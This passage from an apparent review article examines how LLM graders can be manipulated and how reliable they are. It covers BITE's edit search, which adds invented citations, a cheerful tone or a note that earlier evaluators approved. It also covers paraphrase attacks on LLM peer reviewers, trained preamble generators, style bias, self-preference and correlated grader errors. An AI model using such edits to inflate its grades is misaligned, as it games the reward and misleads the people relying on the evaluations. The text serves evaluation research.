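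Some of the gain may also be luck, because BITE reports the best grade seen at any point in the search. Suppose a grader's scores for an answer average 6, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and none of the edits has any effect. The search then simply collects 25 more grades of essentially the same answer. If the grades are normally distributed, the best of the 25 will on average be 1.97 standard deviations above 6, so the search would report a gain of about 0.98 points. The expected gain would be about 0.6 points with 5 attempts and 1.25 with 100, so a longer search looks more successful even when its edits do nothing.

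Grades do vary in this way. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) is about how much one fixed grader's verdicts vary and the noise floor this creates for leaderboards. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran every condition of their experiment five times. An unedited model's average grade over 80 questions varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.12 on a ten-point scale. If the questions vary independently, the standard deviation for a single answer is roughly 0.5 to 1 point. Part of that probably comes from the model writing a different answer each time, so the noise from grading alone would be smaller, but 0.5 is still a reasonable assumption.

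Noise in the grades also causes errors during the search. BITE stores each version's grade and never regrades it, so a version that deserves a 6 but happens to get a 7 can stay in the pool. When the search picks that version and makes a harmless edit, the grader will probably return a 6, and BITE will record the edit as losing a point.

Correcting for lucky grades takes little extra grading. After the search, the researcher can regrade the original and final versions several times each and compare the averages. The new grades played no part in choosing the final version, so selection for lucky grades doesn't inflate either average. Yang and colleagues describe no such regrading by the same grader. They did send final answers to other graders to test transfer, but a lower grade there could reflect the graders' different biases or a lucky grade in the original search.

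The simpler methods offer a partial check on the effect of luck. The single rewrite gets only one grade, so luck does not raise its average. Random edits, repeated rewriting and BITE all pick the best of 25, so all three benefit from luck. On factual AlpacaEval questions, random edits still gained 0.87 points more than repeated rewriting. Luck could explain some of this difference if the eight edits produce more varied grades than repeated rewriting does, but probably not all of it.

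If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, luck could account for about one of the 2.85 points that BITE gained on those questions, which would still leave a large effect. Correcting for luck could change the conclusion for the smaller gains in the paper.

### Searches on research papers

The smaller gains come mainly from a test on automated peer review. The average score given by DeepSeek-R1 rose from 5.67 to 7.63, and the average given by Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 5.28 to 7.44. Scores from the other three graders rose by only 0.49 points for Qwen, 0.48 for Llama and 0.24 for o3-mini. Noise with a standard deviation of only 0.25 would be enough to produce gains the size of Qwen's and Llama's even if none of the edits worked. Qwen had been the easiest grader to influence on chatbot answers, so a grader's weakness on one task is a poor guide to its weakness on another.

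Simpler methods again came close to BITE. With DeepSeek-R1 as the grader, repeatedly asking for clearer prose reached 6.84 and random edits reached 7.31. Repeated rewriting therefore accounted for more than half of BITE's 1.96-point rise, and BITE's choice of edits added 0.32 over random ones.

It is also unclear what the graders were scoring. In the main text, Yang and colleagues warn that authors could use BITE to inflate the scores of their own submissions, but in the appendix they describe generating reviews of AI-written papers and then editing those reviews with BITE. If the appendix is correct, a higher score means the grader rated the review more highly. That does not help an author, because it does not raise the paper's score.

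Other experiments did edit the papers. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) applied established textual attacks to papers submitted to automated reviewers and reports high success rates for most of the attacks. The reviews of the attacked papers also contained less criticism, so the attacks affected the written assessment as well as the score.

*Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Kaneko, 2026) changes only the abstract of the paper being reviewed. In each step, a language model writes eight paraphrases of the abstract. The reviewer model grades the full paper eight times with each paraphrase, and the search averages those grades. In the next step, the paraphrasing model uses the earlier attempts and their scores to write versions meant to score higher. After 32 steps, the search returns the version with the highest average. This takes about 2,000 grades per paper, compared with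 25 for BITE.

Unlike BITE, the method checks each candidate. It discards a paraphrase if an automatic measure of similarity to the original falls below 0.85, or if perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text, rises by more than 20%. Three doctoral students also compared 64 of the resulting abstracts with the originals, scoring each 2 if the meaning was the same, 1 if it was partly different and 0 if it was completely different. Their averages were 1.7, 1.7 and 1.8, about the same as for ordinary paraphrases. This is much better evidence that the meaning was preserved than BITE's similarity figures, but a student whose average was 1.7 must have found some change in meaning in at least 15% of the abstracts.

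Under the NeurIPS guidelines, which use a scale from 1 to 6, the average score rose from 2.3 to between 4.1 and 4.8 when GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 or Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the paraphrases. Paraphrases by two open models, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, raised it to 3.3 and 2.9. A clearer abstract might justify a slightly higher overall rating, but hardly two extra points when the research is unchanged.

Part of the gain here is also luck. Averaging eight grades reduces a standard deviation of 0.5 to about 0.18, but the search picks the highest of about 256 averages, which would still be about half a point too high. Kaneko also included only papers that the graders had scored below half of the maximum. Some of those scores were low by chance, and those papers would score higher on a second grading without any edit.

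For comparison, Kaneko generated the same number of ordinary paraphrases without showing the model any scores, and the average grade rose by only 0.2 to 0.5 points at the four conferences with a clear figure. If Kaneko also kept the best-scoring paraphrase, luck and rewording together explain at most about half a point of the search's gain. The papers rewritten by the search also averaged 3.2 to 3.8 with graders the search had not used, compared with 2.7 for the originals. The search could not have selected for lucky grades from those graders, so a good part of the rise is real.

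### Training a model to find the changes

All these searches start again with each new text. Alazraki and colleagues instead trained a model in advance to elicit answers that a grader rewards. The model reads a question and writes a preamble, a set of instructions that a second model receives along with the question. The second model, whose parameters never change, then writes the answer, which the first model does not edit.

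For each training question, the preamble generator writes two preambles. The second model answers the question once with each, and a grader, Command R+, scores the two answers from 1 to 10. Training then minimises

loss = [(R − R′) − β(D − D′)]²

R and R′ are the two scores. D and D′ measure how much more probable each preamble has become since training began, using the same log ratio as DPO. The constant β limits how quickly the generator moves away from its starting point. If the scores are 9 and 7 and β is 2, the loss is zero when D exceeds D′ by 1, meaning the better preamble has become about 2.7 times more probable relative to the worse one. Over many questions, the generator learns to write preambles that lead to high scores.

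By the paper's count, the training set contains about 50,000 questions, so a single pass needs around 100,000 grades. After training, the attack takes little computation because the generator writes one preamble for each new question without querying the grader.

The team tested the generator on MT-Bench, a set of questions it had not seen in training. The average score rose from 7.29 to 7.93 for the small model Command R7B, from 7.83 to 8.18 for Command R, and from 8.06 to 8.22 for Llama 3.1 70B. These gains are smaller than BITE's but easier to interpret, because the team did not pick the best of many grades for each question and every figure averages five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.10. Command R7B's gain of 0.64 is much larger than that deviation, while Llama's gain of 0.16 is closer to it.

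A new preamble can change what an answer claims, so the team checked whether the answers had become more accurate. Maths and reasoning questions showed the largest rises in score, but Command R7B answered 25% of them correctly both with and without the preambles. The answers did have clearer layouts, with labelled steps and headings, and the team suggests that this alone may explain the higher scores. Those two categories had only about 40 answers, too few to detect a small change in accuracy. The result is still good evidence of inflation, because the grader was given the correct solutions.

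The preambles for the Command models read like sensible plans for an answer, while those for Llama tended to repeat the same phrases. When the generator received no instruction at all, it produced strings of apparently meaningless characters, which also raised the scores. A person looking for weaknesses in a grader would be unlikely to try such strings.

The same experiment tested fixed versions of three of BITE's edits, which were extra length, a claim of popularity and an invented citation. Each changed the average score by between −0.17 and +0.11 points. These results differ sharply from BITE's, but the two are compatible because the graders differ and BITE can combine edits and drop those that fail. Still, it seems unlikely that any one of these edits reliably adds a point, and the small changes are another reason to regrade BITE's final answers.

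### Which graders the searches have beaten

A deployed grading service may be harder to influence than a model with a published prompt. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* compares attacks using a testing framework called RobustJudge. In its test of a commercial service, adaptive search alone did not consistently inflate grades.

None of these searches targeted a grader released in 2026, so the gains may differ in size on the graders that developers use now. Yang and colleagues used five graders, none of which is current in October 2026. DeepSeek, for example, has moved from R1 to its V4 series. Kaneko used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Alazraki and colleagues used Command R+ and GPT-3.5. Newer models may have lost some of these biases or acquired others. Testing this would take only a few dozen grades per question.

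## Style neutrality: whether a grade depends on form

BITE raised grades with edits that mostly left an answer's claims unchanged, so style neutrality looks false. How much this matters depends on whether a developer needs every grade to stay the same when only style changes, or only needs better answers to keep scoring higher than worse ones.

### Three strengths of neutrality

Let J(x) be the grade of an answer x, averaged over repeated gradings to remove noise, and let T be an edit that changes only style. Style neutrality can then mean any of the following:

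- **Strict neutrality:** J(T(x)) = J(x) for every answer and every style edit.
- **Average neutrality:** the changes J(T(x)) − J(x) average to zero over a set of answers, although individual grades may rise or fall.
- **Ranking neutrality:** if one answer is better in substance than another, it gets the higher grade whatever style each is written in.

Strict neutrality implies average neutrality. It also implies ranking neutrality, provided the grader ranks the answers correctly when they share a style. But a grader can be neutral on average and still let style reverse a ranking. Here are invented grades for three answers to the earlier question about how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge:

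| Answer | Plain | With headings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with advice to cool the rice quickly | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| Correct, without the cooling advice | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| Wrong about how long rice keeps | 3 | 2 | −1 |

The changes average to zero, but the answer without the cooling advice gets 8 when it has headings, which is higher than the most complete answer gets in either style. Conversely, a grader that adds half a point to any answer with headings is not neutral on average, but it still correctly ranks answers that differ in substance if their grades always differ by at least a point before the bonus.

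Even if style edits don't change a grade on average, that gives almost no protection against a search, because the search keeps only the edits that raise the grade. If each of eight edits is equally likely to raise a grade by a point or lower it by a point, independently of the others, the average effect is zero, but at least one edit raises the grade for about 255 answers in every 256.

Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 audit of 21 graders, covering roughly 541,000 judgements, that found a negligible bias towards longer answers in every grader (below 0.011 on the audit's measure). BITE, whose edits include added length, raised grades by a point or more. Measurements of style bias may differ this much because a search that picks the edit for each answer can produce large gains on individual answers even when the average effect is near zero.

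Ranking neutrality is not enough for training, because it still lets style affect the scores of answers of equal substance. If GRPO samples four equally good answers and the grader adds half a point to those with headings, the algorithm reinforces those answers over the others.

### Whether style is part of quality

The strongest objection to all three definitions is that form can make an answer better. Headings help a reader find the relevant part of a long answer, and an extra sentence of explanation can make a short one understandable. A grader that ignored such things would judge an answer's usefulness poorly.

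People tend to prefer answers with a positive tone. On the website Chatbot Arena (now Arena), users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which Arena published in April 2025, used a language model to classify the tone of the answers. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative.

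Chen and colleagues found a similar dependence in MT-Bench's human votes. A simple predictor that used only surface form matched 67.4% of the votes, compared with 50% for guessing. They could not tell whether people were voting for length itself or for something that tends to come with it. Either way, a grader that ignored form would often disagree with people.

The right style also depends on the request. Very negative answers beat neutral ones in 54% of Arena's comparisons, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them as a joke. A grader would be right to penalise the same tone in an answer about a medical diagnosis.

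The objection therefore succeeds against strict neutrality as a general goal. A grader told to assess helpfulness should give some credit for a layout that helps, but no more than the layout is worth to readers. If adding headings makes an answer worth 0.3 points more to readers and the grader adds 1.2, then 0.3 of the rise is warranted and the other 0.9 is score inflation.

To measure the warranted part, researchers would need human ratings of the same answer in different styles. They could randomly give each reader either the plain version or the version with headings and compare the average ratings. Arena's votes cannot isolate the effect of style, because a model that writes cheerfully also differs from its rivals in knowledge, length and many other ways. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (August 2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this limit and say they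 hope to run randomised trials.

Ratings alone would not show whether a grader should reward a style, since readers may like a style that does not help them. Researchers could also test how quickly readers find a particular fact, how many questions they can answer afterwards, and whether they notice a planted error. If headings raise ratings and help readers find facts, there is good reason to reward them. But if a cheerful tone raises ratings and makes readers miss more errors, readers share the grader's bias, and matching the grader to their ratings would preserve it.

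Some evidence suggests that people and language models share such biases. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers, and described a concerning bias in the resulting judgements of factual errors. Human ratings can therefore show whether a grader responds to style more strongly than people do, but they cannot show on their own whether people's response is sensible.

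A rough comparison suggests that graders may give style more weight than people do. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) compared rankings of eight leading models. The ranking from Arena-Hard, which uses a grader, had a correlation of 0.81 with the ranking from Chatbot Arena's human votes. With HELM, a collection of tests with known answers, the human ranking had a correlation of 0.68 and the grader's only 0.40. With LiveBench, another such test, the figures were 0.65 and 0.51. Because there were only eight models, a change in the position of one or two could account for much of the gap, so this is only weak evidence.

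### How much style counts against substance

Feuer and colleagues also tested whether graders give style more weight than correctness. They changed the grader's instructions so that it judged completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness separately and also stated an overall preference. The graded models were mostly versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model, trained in different ways.

Four graders from OpenAI and Anthropic took part. On average, the correlation across models between the overall score and the style score was 0.999, compared with 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

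The paper treats this as a sign that graders implicitly weight style above the other criteria. But the near-perfect correlation is weak evidence that style causes the overall preference. A grader that chooses an answer first and then sets the separate scores to match would produce the same pattern, and the correlation for correctness is also high.

In the more informative experiment, Feuer and colleagues made four altered sets of their top-scoring model's answers. For one set, they edited each answer by hand to make one important fact wrong, for example by changing "always" to "never". For the others, GPT-4o mini rewrote the answers to be repetitive, as short as possible, or sarcastic, with instructions to leave the factual claims alone. The same model then graded all the sets against the same baseline.

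| Change to the answers | Loss in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A model that started with a 50% win rate would fall to about 44% after the errors and about 19% after the compression. That is a clear failure of ranking neutrality if the compressed answers kept their substance.

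Some of the losses were warranted. The rewriting prompt asked for an obnoxious and irritating tone, which most users would dislike, and extreme compression can remove explanations that a reader needs. A single error in a long, otherwise correct answer may also deserve only a modest penalty, and the grader may not have known the fact. Even so, it is hard to justify penalising brevity nearly five times as heavily as getting an important fact wrong.

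These graders date from 2023 and 2024. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues tested seven newer ones, though all were small models, and found that their verdicts rarely changed when only form changed. Longer sentences got slightly better grades, with a correlation between length and grade of 0.025 to 0.114, depending on the grader.

This contrasts with the older results, and newer graders may well be less sensitive to simple changes of form. But the tests also differ in what they asked graders to judge. Chen and colleagues asked a narrow question about single sentences, while Feuer and colleagues asked for a general preference between whole answers, which leaves a grader far more room to reward style.

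### Which features went with higher grades

Yang and colleagues used a regression to find out which features of style their five graders rewarded. For each version of an answer produced by the attacks, they calculated how far the grade and the style features had moved from the original. They then fitted an equation of this form for each grader:

change in grade = β₀ + β₁ × change in feature 1 + β₂ × change in feature 2 + … + error

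A positive coefficient β means that grades tended to rise when the feature increased and the other features stayed the same. Yang and colleagues describe 18 features, but their appendix defines only ten. These include the number of tokens, paragraphs, list items and emojis, a readability score, and measures of sentiment and formality.

Length and italics had positive coefficients for all five graders, but the effect of special characters varied. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B gave higher grades to answers with more special characters, with coefficients of about 0.25, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 gave them lower grades. Yang and colleagues call each grader's set of coefficients its "vulnerability fingerprint". Because these sets differ, a correction for style has to be fitted to each grader separately. A correction fitted to Gemini and applied to o3-mini's grades would take points off for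 special characters, which o3-mini already marks down.

The coefficients are a weaker guide to what caused the higher grades. BITE's template for invented citations puts the book title in italics, so the coefficient for italics may partly measure the effect of fake evidence. Irrelevant details and the note about earlier evaluators also make an answer longer, so their effects can look like a preference for length.

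The search would also tend to make length and grade rise together even if something other than length produced the gains. Later versions contain more edits and are usually longer, and by that stage the search has dropped the versions with the lowest grades. A cleaner test would apply each edit on its own to a random half of the answers.

### Style control

Style control is an attempt to remove the effect of style after grading. Researchers estimate how much of the score stylistic features explain, then subtract that part. Suppose a regression finds that grades rise by 0.3 points for every 100 words above the average and by 0.2 for every heading. An answer graded 8.5 with 200 extra words and three headings loses 0.6 points for length and 0.6 for headings, which leaves 7.3.

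For comparisons between two answers, the correction goes into the Bradley–Terry model. Chatbot Arena uses it to give each model, rather than each answer, a strength s, and Li and colleagues added a term for style:

log-odds that A wins = s(A) − s(B) + γz

When length is the only feature, z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. A 20-token difference therefore counts for more when the answers are short: z is about 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. The regression estimates the strengths and the style coefficient γ together from all the votes.

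Suppose γ is 1.2, and a model that writes 600 tokens is compared with an equally strong model that writes 300. Then z is 1/3 and the log-odds are 0.4, so the wordier model wins about 60% of the time. Without the style term, those extra wins would count as evidence of greater strength.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, also from 2024, by Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto, is a precedent for this idea. AlpacaEval uses a grader to compare a model's answers with a baseline's, and the paper's correction estimates what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long. Li and colleagues controlled for length and for the number of headings, bold passages and lists in Chatbot Arena, and found that length had by far the largest effect.

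After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

Style control is still in use. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without it. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that controls for length, markdown and the time an answer takes to load.

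These rankings mostly adjust human votes, but the method applies to grades in the same way and has the same main weakness, which is that it can remove credit a longer answer deserves along with credit it doesn't. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation may make the answer both longer and better. A regression that includes only length will attribute some of that improvement to length and subtract it.

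Balancing the data in advance can also go wrong. RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, limits the length of the better answer in each pair to stop models from scoring well just by favouring longer answers. Chen and colleagues found that this reversed the problem. The shorter answer is now the correct choice in 59.7% of pairs, so a reward model can do better than chance just by favouring shorter answers.

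RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models, has a better design. It includes each pair of answers at three levels of style, so a test can measure ranking neutrality directly by comparing a plain correct answer with an elaborate wrong one. A predictor that uses only surface form gets 54.7% of RM-Bench's pairs right, compared with 62.4% of RewardBench's.

### Why BITE's gains survived the correction

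Yang and colleagues tested whether style control removes BITE's gains. They collected answers from all their attacks, fitted a regression that predicts the grade from style features, and subtracted the predicted contribution of style. They also tried a kernel regression on all 18 features, which can represent combinations of features and non-linear effects, such as the tenth heading adding less than the first. The table shows how much higher BITE's answers scored than the originals.

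| Benchmark and type of grading | No correction | Linear | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, single answers | 2.19 | 2.19 | 2.16 |
| AlpacaEval, pairs | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| Arena-Hard, single answers | 2.41 | 2.19 | 2.17 |
| Arena-Hard, pairs | 1.54 | 1.55 | 1.51 |

The correction made its largest reduction, about a tenth, for single answers on Arena-Hard, and removed almost nothing elsewhere. Yang and colleagues conclude that BITE exploits biases too subtle for simple features to capture.

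That conclusion seems inconsistent with both their other regression, in which length strongly predicted higher grades from every grader, and the list of features. Most of BITE's edits have an obvious counterpart in that list, such as token count for added length, emoji count for emojis, sentiment score for a cheerful tone and citation-marker count for invented references. Only the irrelevant detail and the note about earlier evaluators have no counterpart.

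Much of this may be because the correction was fitted by comparing grades of answers to different questions, while the regression behind the fingerprints compares versions of the same answer. A short answer to an easy question may deserve a 9 and a long answer to a hard one a 5. Such differences can hide a preference for length that is clear when the question stays the same. A correction fitted to changes within each question might remove more of the gain.

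Clearer answers and lucky grades may also explain part of the gain, and a correction for style should not remove that part. But another result suggests that much of the gain depends on form. Yang and colleagues had a model rewrite both the original and the edited answers to remove stylistic elements, then graded them again. BITE's advantage for single answers fell from 2.19 to 0.38 points on AlpacaEval and from 2.41 to 0.06 on Arena-Hard. Style does not explain the whole fall, because regrading also removed the benefit of lucky grades and the rewriting may have deleted some of the false additions. But the fall is much larger than under either regression.

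Even a well-fitted correction would cover only the features on its list. Suppose a grader adds 1 point for length and 0.8 for a cheerful tone, and the correction covers only length. In ordinary answers, cheerfulness and length may go together, so subtracting the effect of length also removes some of the effect of tone. But a search can find a cheerful rewrite of similar length, like BITE's, which raises the grade without increasing the correction. A non-linear regression does not help, because it fits a more flexible curve to the same features.

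Adding features to the list helps, but others that matter may still be missing. When Arena added emojis and tone in 2025, the ranking changed again. Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two more additions in May 2026, after Arena began to collect some votes in the middle of ordinary conversations. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies.

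Arena could find these biases by studying votes it had already collected, but a search that receives corrected grades can find a new bias before anyone has thought to measure it. If greater length no longer raises the grade, the search drops it and keeps the features that still do.

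## Grader independence: whether graders share their errors

A second grader is useful mainly when it misjudges different answers from the first. Three things can prevent this. A grader related to the policy may miss the policy's characteristic faults. A grader may make the same errors as other graders. Or an answer may contain something that changes how the grader works, so that it stops assessing the answer on its merits. Grader independence can therefore mean independence from the policy, from other graders or from the answer being graded.

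Graders can be independent of the policy they grade without being independent of each other, or vice versa. Suppose models from two companies grade a policy from a third. Neither grader is related to the policy, but if both give extra points for invented citations, they are not independent of each other. Now suppose the graders are an outside model and the model the policy was built from. If the parent model overrates phrases the policy often uses and the outside model overrates long answers, their errors may be unrelated, even though the parent model is closely related to the policy.

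BITE's note that earlier evaluators approved of the answer breaks graders' independence through the text itself. A grader with no connection to the policy may still defer to the note, and several graders can make the same error because they all read it.

### Graders that favour their own answers

The simplest case of a related grader is a model that grades its own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model. Each model summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, then compared its own summaries with summaries by the other models and by people, without being told who wrote which. The team ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the probabilities.

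Comparing two models' judgements of the same pair of summaries can reveal a bias towards their own work without human ratings. For example, GPT-4 might give its own summary a 70% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, while GPT-3.5 gives its own a 60% chance of being better than GPT-4's. These figures should total 100%, because both models are judging the same two summaries, but they total 130%. In the actual results, the total exceeded 100% for every pair of models. A difference in quality can't explain this, because it would raise one figure and lower the other.

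Panickssery and colleagues suspected that the models favoured their own summaries because they recognised them. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so with over 90% accuracy, and the better a model recognised its summaries, the more it preferred them. This suggests that recognition causes the preference, but a model trained to pick out its own summaries may keep picking them when asked which summary is better. A model may also prefer its own summaries without recognising them, because it writes the kind of summary that its training favours and may grade by the same standard.

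In another test, the team labelled the summaries with their sources and then swapped the labels. On one of the two collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary falsely labelled as theirs, so their verdicts did not depend on the text alone. The swap made no clear difference on the other collection or for Llama 2.

Later work has mostly examined whether self-preference remains after correcting for answer quality, since a strong model may rate its own answers highly because they are good. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes comparing how often a grader votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. A grader is often unsure about questions it got wrong, so it will make some bad choices on them regardless of who wrote the answers. Only the amount by which the first rate exceeds the second counts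 as self-preference.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 showed the largest raw preference for its own selections, but nearly every other grader also rated them highly. After the analysis accounted for quality and excluded two graders that barely distinguished good from bad, no positive self-preference remained. A second analysis with all ten graders found none that was statistically significant, although the graders varied a good deal.

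*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found self-preference in every grader it tested on medical questions. It compared the rank each grader gave its own answer with the rank the other graders gave it, so a generous grader's higher scores could not distort the result. The bias ranged from 0.32 to 2.94 places and did not vary with answer quality. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier studies that adjusted for answer quality and still found that graders preferred their own model family. Self-preference therefore seems real for some graders and tasks, but its size in one experiment is a poor guide to its size in another.

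Other graders are an imperfect standard for these corrections. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measured self-preference against three "gold judges" from different companies and acknowledges that biases towards authority or sentiment may affect its results. If the gold judges share a bias with the grader under test, the comparison will not reveal it.

A grader that favours its own answers may do little harm in training if it raises all their scores equally, because GRPO compares each answer only with others from the same policy. Even when one network is both policy and grader, as in DeepSeek-V4, the preference matters only if the grader raises scores more for the answers most typical of itself. Training then reinforces the traits of those answers over better alternatives.

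### Graders that favour their students

A policy may also be related to a grader through its training data. Developers often train models on answers written by a stronger model. If the stronger model later grades the policy, it may favour traits the policy learned from it. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named this effect and measured it under controlled conditions.

They had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained copies of a small model, the students, each on one teacher's answers. The small model had no earlier instruction training, so the students were less likely to have already learned another model's style. The teachers then graded the students against each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

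The preference leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the grader. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o grades and 40% when Gemini grades. The average is 50%, and 60% exceeds it by a fifth, so the student's excess is 20%. The score averages this excess over the two students. Here are the results for two kinds of student, averaged over the benchmarks:

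| Teachers, who also grade | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

For evenly matched students, a score of 23.6% means each wins about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher grades and 38% when the other teacher does, a difference easily large enough to reverse a ranking.

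The measure only detects a grader that favours its own student more than the other teacher does. If GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences, each may overrate both students equally, so the scores near zero do not show that they are neutral.

The effect is larger when the grader is more closely related to the student's teacher. With the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the graders were other models from the same series (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and to 2.8% when they were models from older series (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro). The effect also grew with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

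Self-recognition does not seem to be the cause, because the teachers identified their students' answers at about chance level. A small trained classifier, however, named the right teacher 82.4% of the time, so the answers carried a recognisable signature. Much of that signature was style and format. In a later run with GPT and Gemini, rewriting the answers to neutralise style cut the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralising format cut it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, neither rewrite took the score below 14%. Preference leakage therefore arises partly because graders are not neutral about style, which favours particular policies.

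In most of these experiments, the teachers write training answers, but in AI-feedback training the grader usually supplies only labels. Li and colleagues also had the teachers choose between pairs of existing answers, then trained the students on those choices with DPO. The score was 5.2%, much lower than when students imitated the teachers' answers. However, a single round of DPO applies fairly little optimisation pressure, so we cannot infer from this how much would leak in a longer run.

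### Graders that share the policy's mistakes

A grader can also resemble a policy without a known connection to it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this resemblance with a score called CAPA:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. If each gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right, both will be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they should agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, the similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. CAPA also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

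Goel and colleagues had nine graders mark answers by 39 models to 8,707 hard questions as right or wrong, without seeing the solutions. The correlation between a model's grade and its similarity to the grader averaged 0.84. Accurate models tend to resemble accurate graders, so the researchers controlled for accuracy, and the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

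The paper calls this affinity bias, but much of it may be shared error. If the grader and the policy have learned the same false claim, the grader will accept the policy's mistake even if it does not otherwise favour the policy. Choosing a grader from another company does not prevent this.

### What a majority vote can correct

Developers sometimes combine several graders, hoping the others will outvote a mistaken one. Suppose three graders each choose the wrong answer in 20% of comparisons. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time, and exactly two are wrong 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6% of the time. The majority is therefore wrong 10.4% of the time, about half as often as a single grader.

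Now suppose that in half of the comparisons a shared cause makes all three graders return the same verdict, which is still wrong 20% of the time. In the other half, they err independently as before. The majority's error rate is then 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10.4%, or 15.2%.

| Outcome | Independent errors | Shared cause in half of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Majority wrong | 10.4% | 15.2% |
| All three wrong | 0.8% | 10.4% |
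| All three agree | 52% | 76% |
| Unanimous verdict wrong | 1.5% | 13.7% |

When graders share errors, taking a vote among them still helps, but much less than it would if their errors were independent. The graders also agree unanimously more often, and their agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct. This is a problem for anyone who keeps only the preference labels on which all graders agree.

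A formula from survey sampling expresses the loss as an effective number of graders. With n graders whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In the example with the shared cause, ρ is 0.5, so three graders are worth 3/2 = 1.5 independent ones. At that correlation, a panel of any size is worth at most two. The formula describes how much an average of the verdicts varies, so it doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote.

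### How often errors coincide

Strong evidence shows that models share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair answered wrongly. On one leaderboard, covering 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another, covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, as did accurate models, even when their architectures and developers differed.

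Graders on a panel that compares pairs share their errors when they misjudge the same pairs. Checking whether they also agree on the wrong answer adds little, because each comparison has only one wrong choice, so two mistaken graders must agree unless they can declare a tie.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how much graders share their errors, using ten graders made from five small open models with two prompts each. The average correlation between their errors on the benchmark RewardBench was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent graders. Three much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right on 91 to 93% of pairs, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent graders would, and the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent graders.

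If these three graders had made errors independently, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time. It was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than the graders' average accuracy of 92%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons, the vote was right 68% of the time, below their average of 71%.

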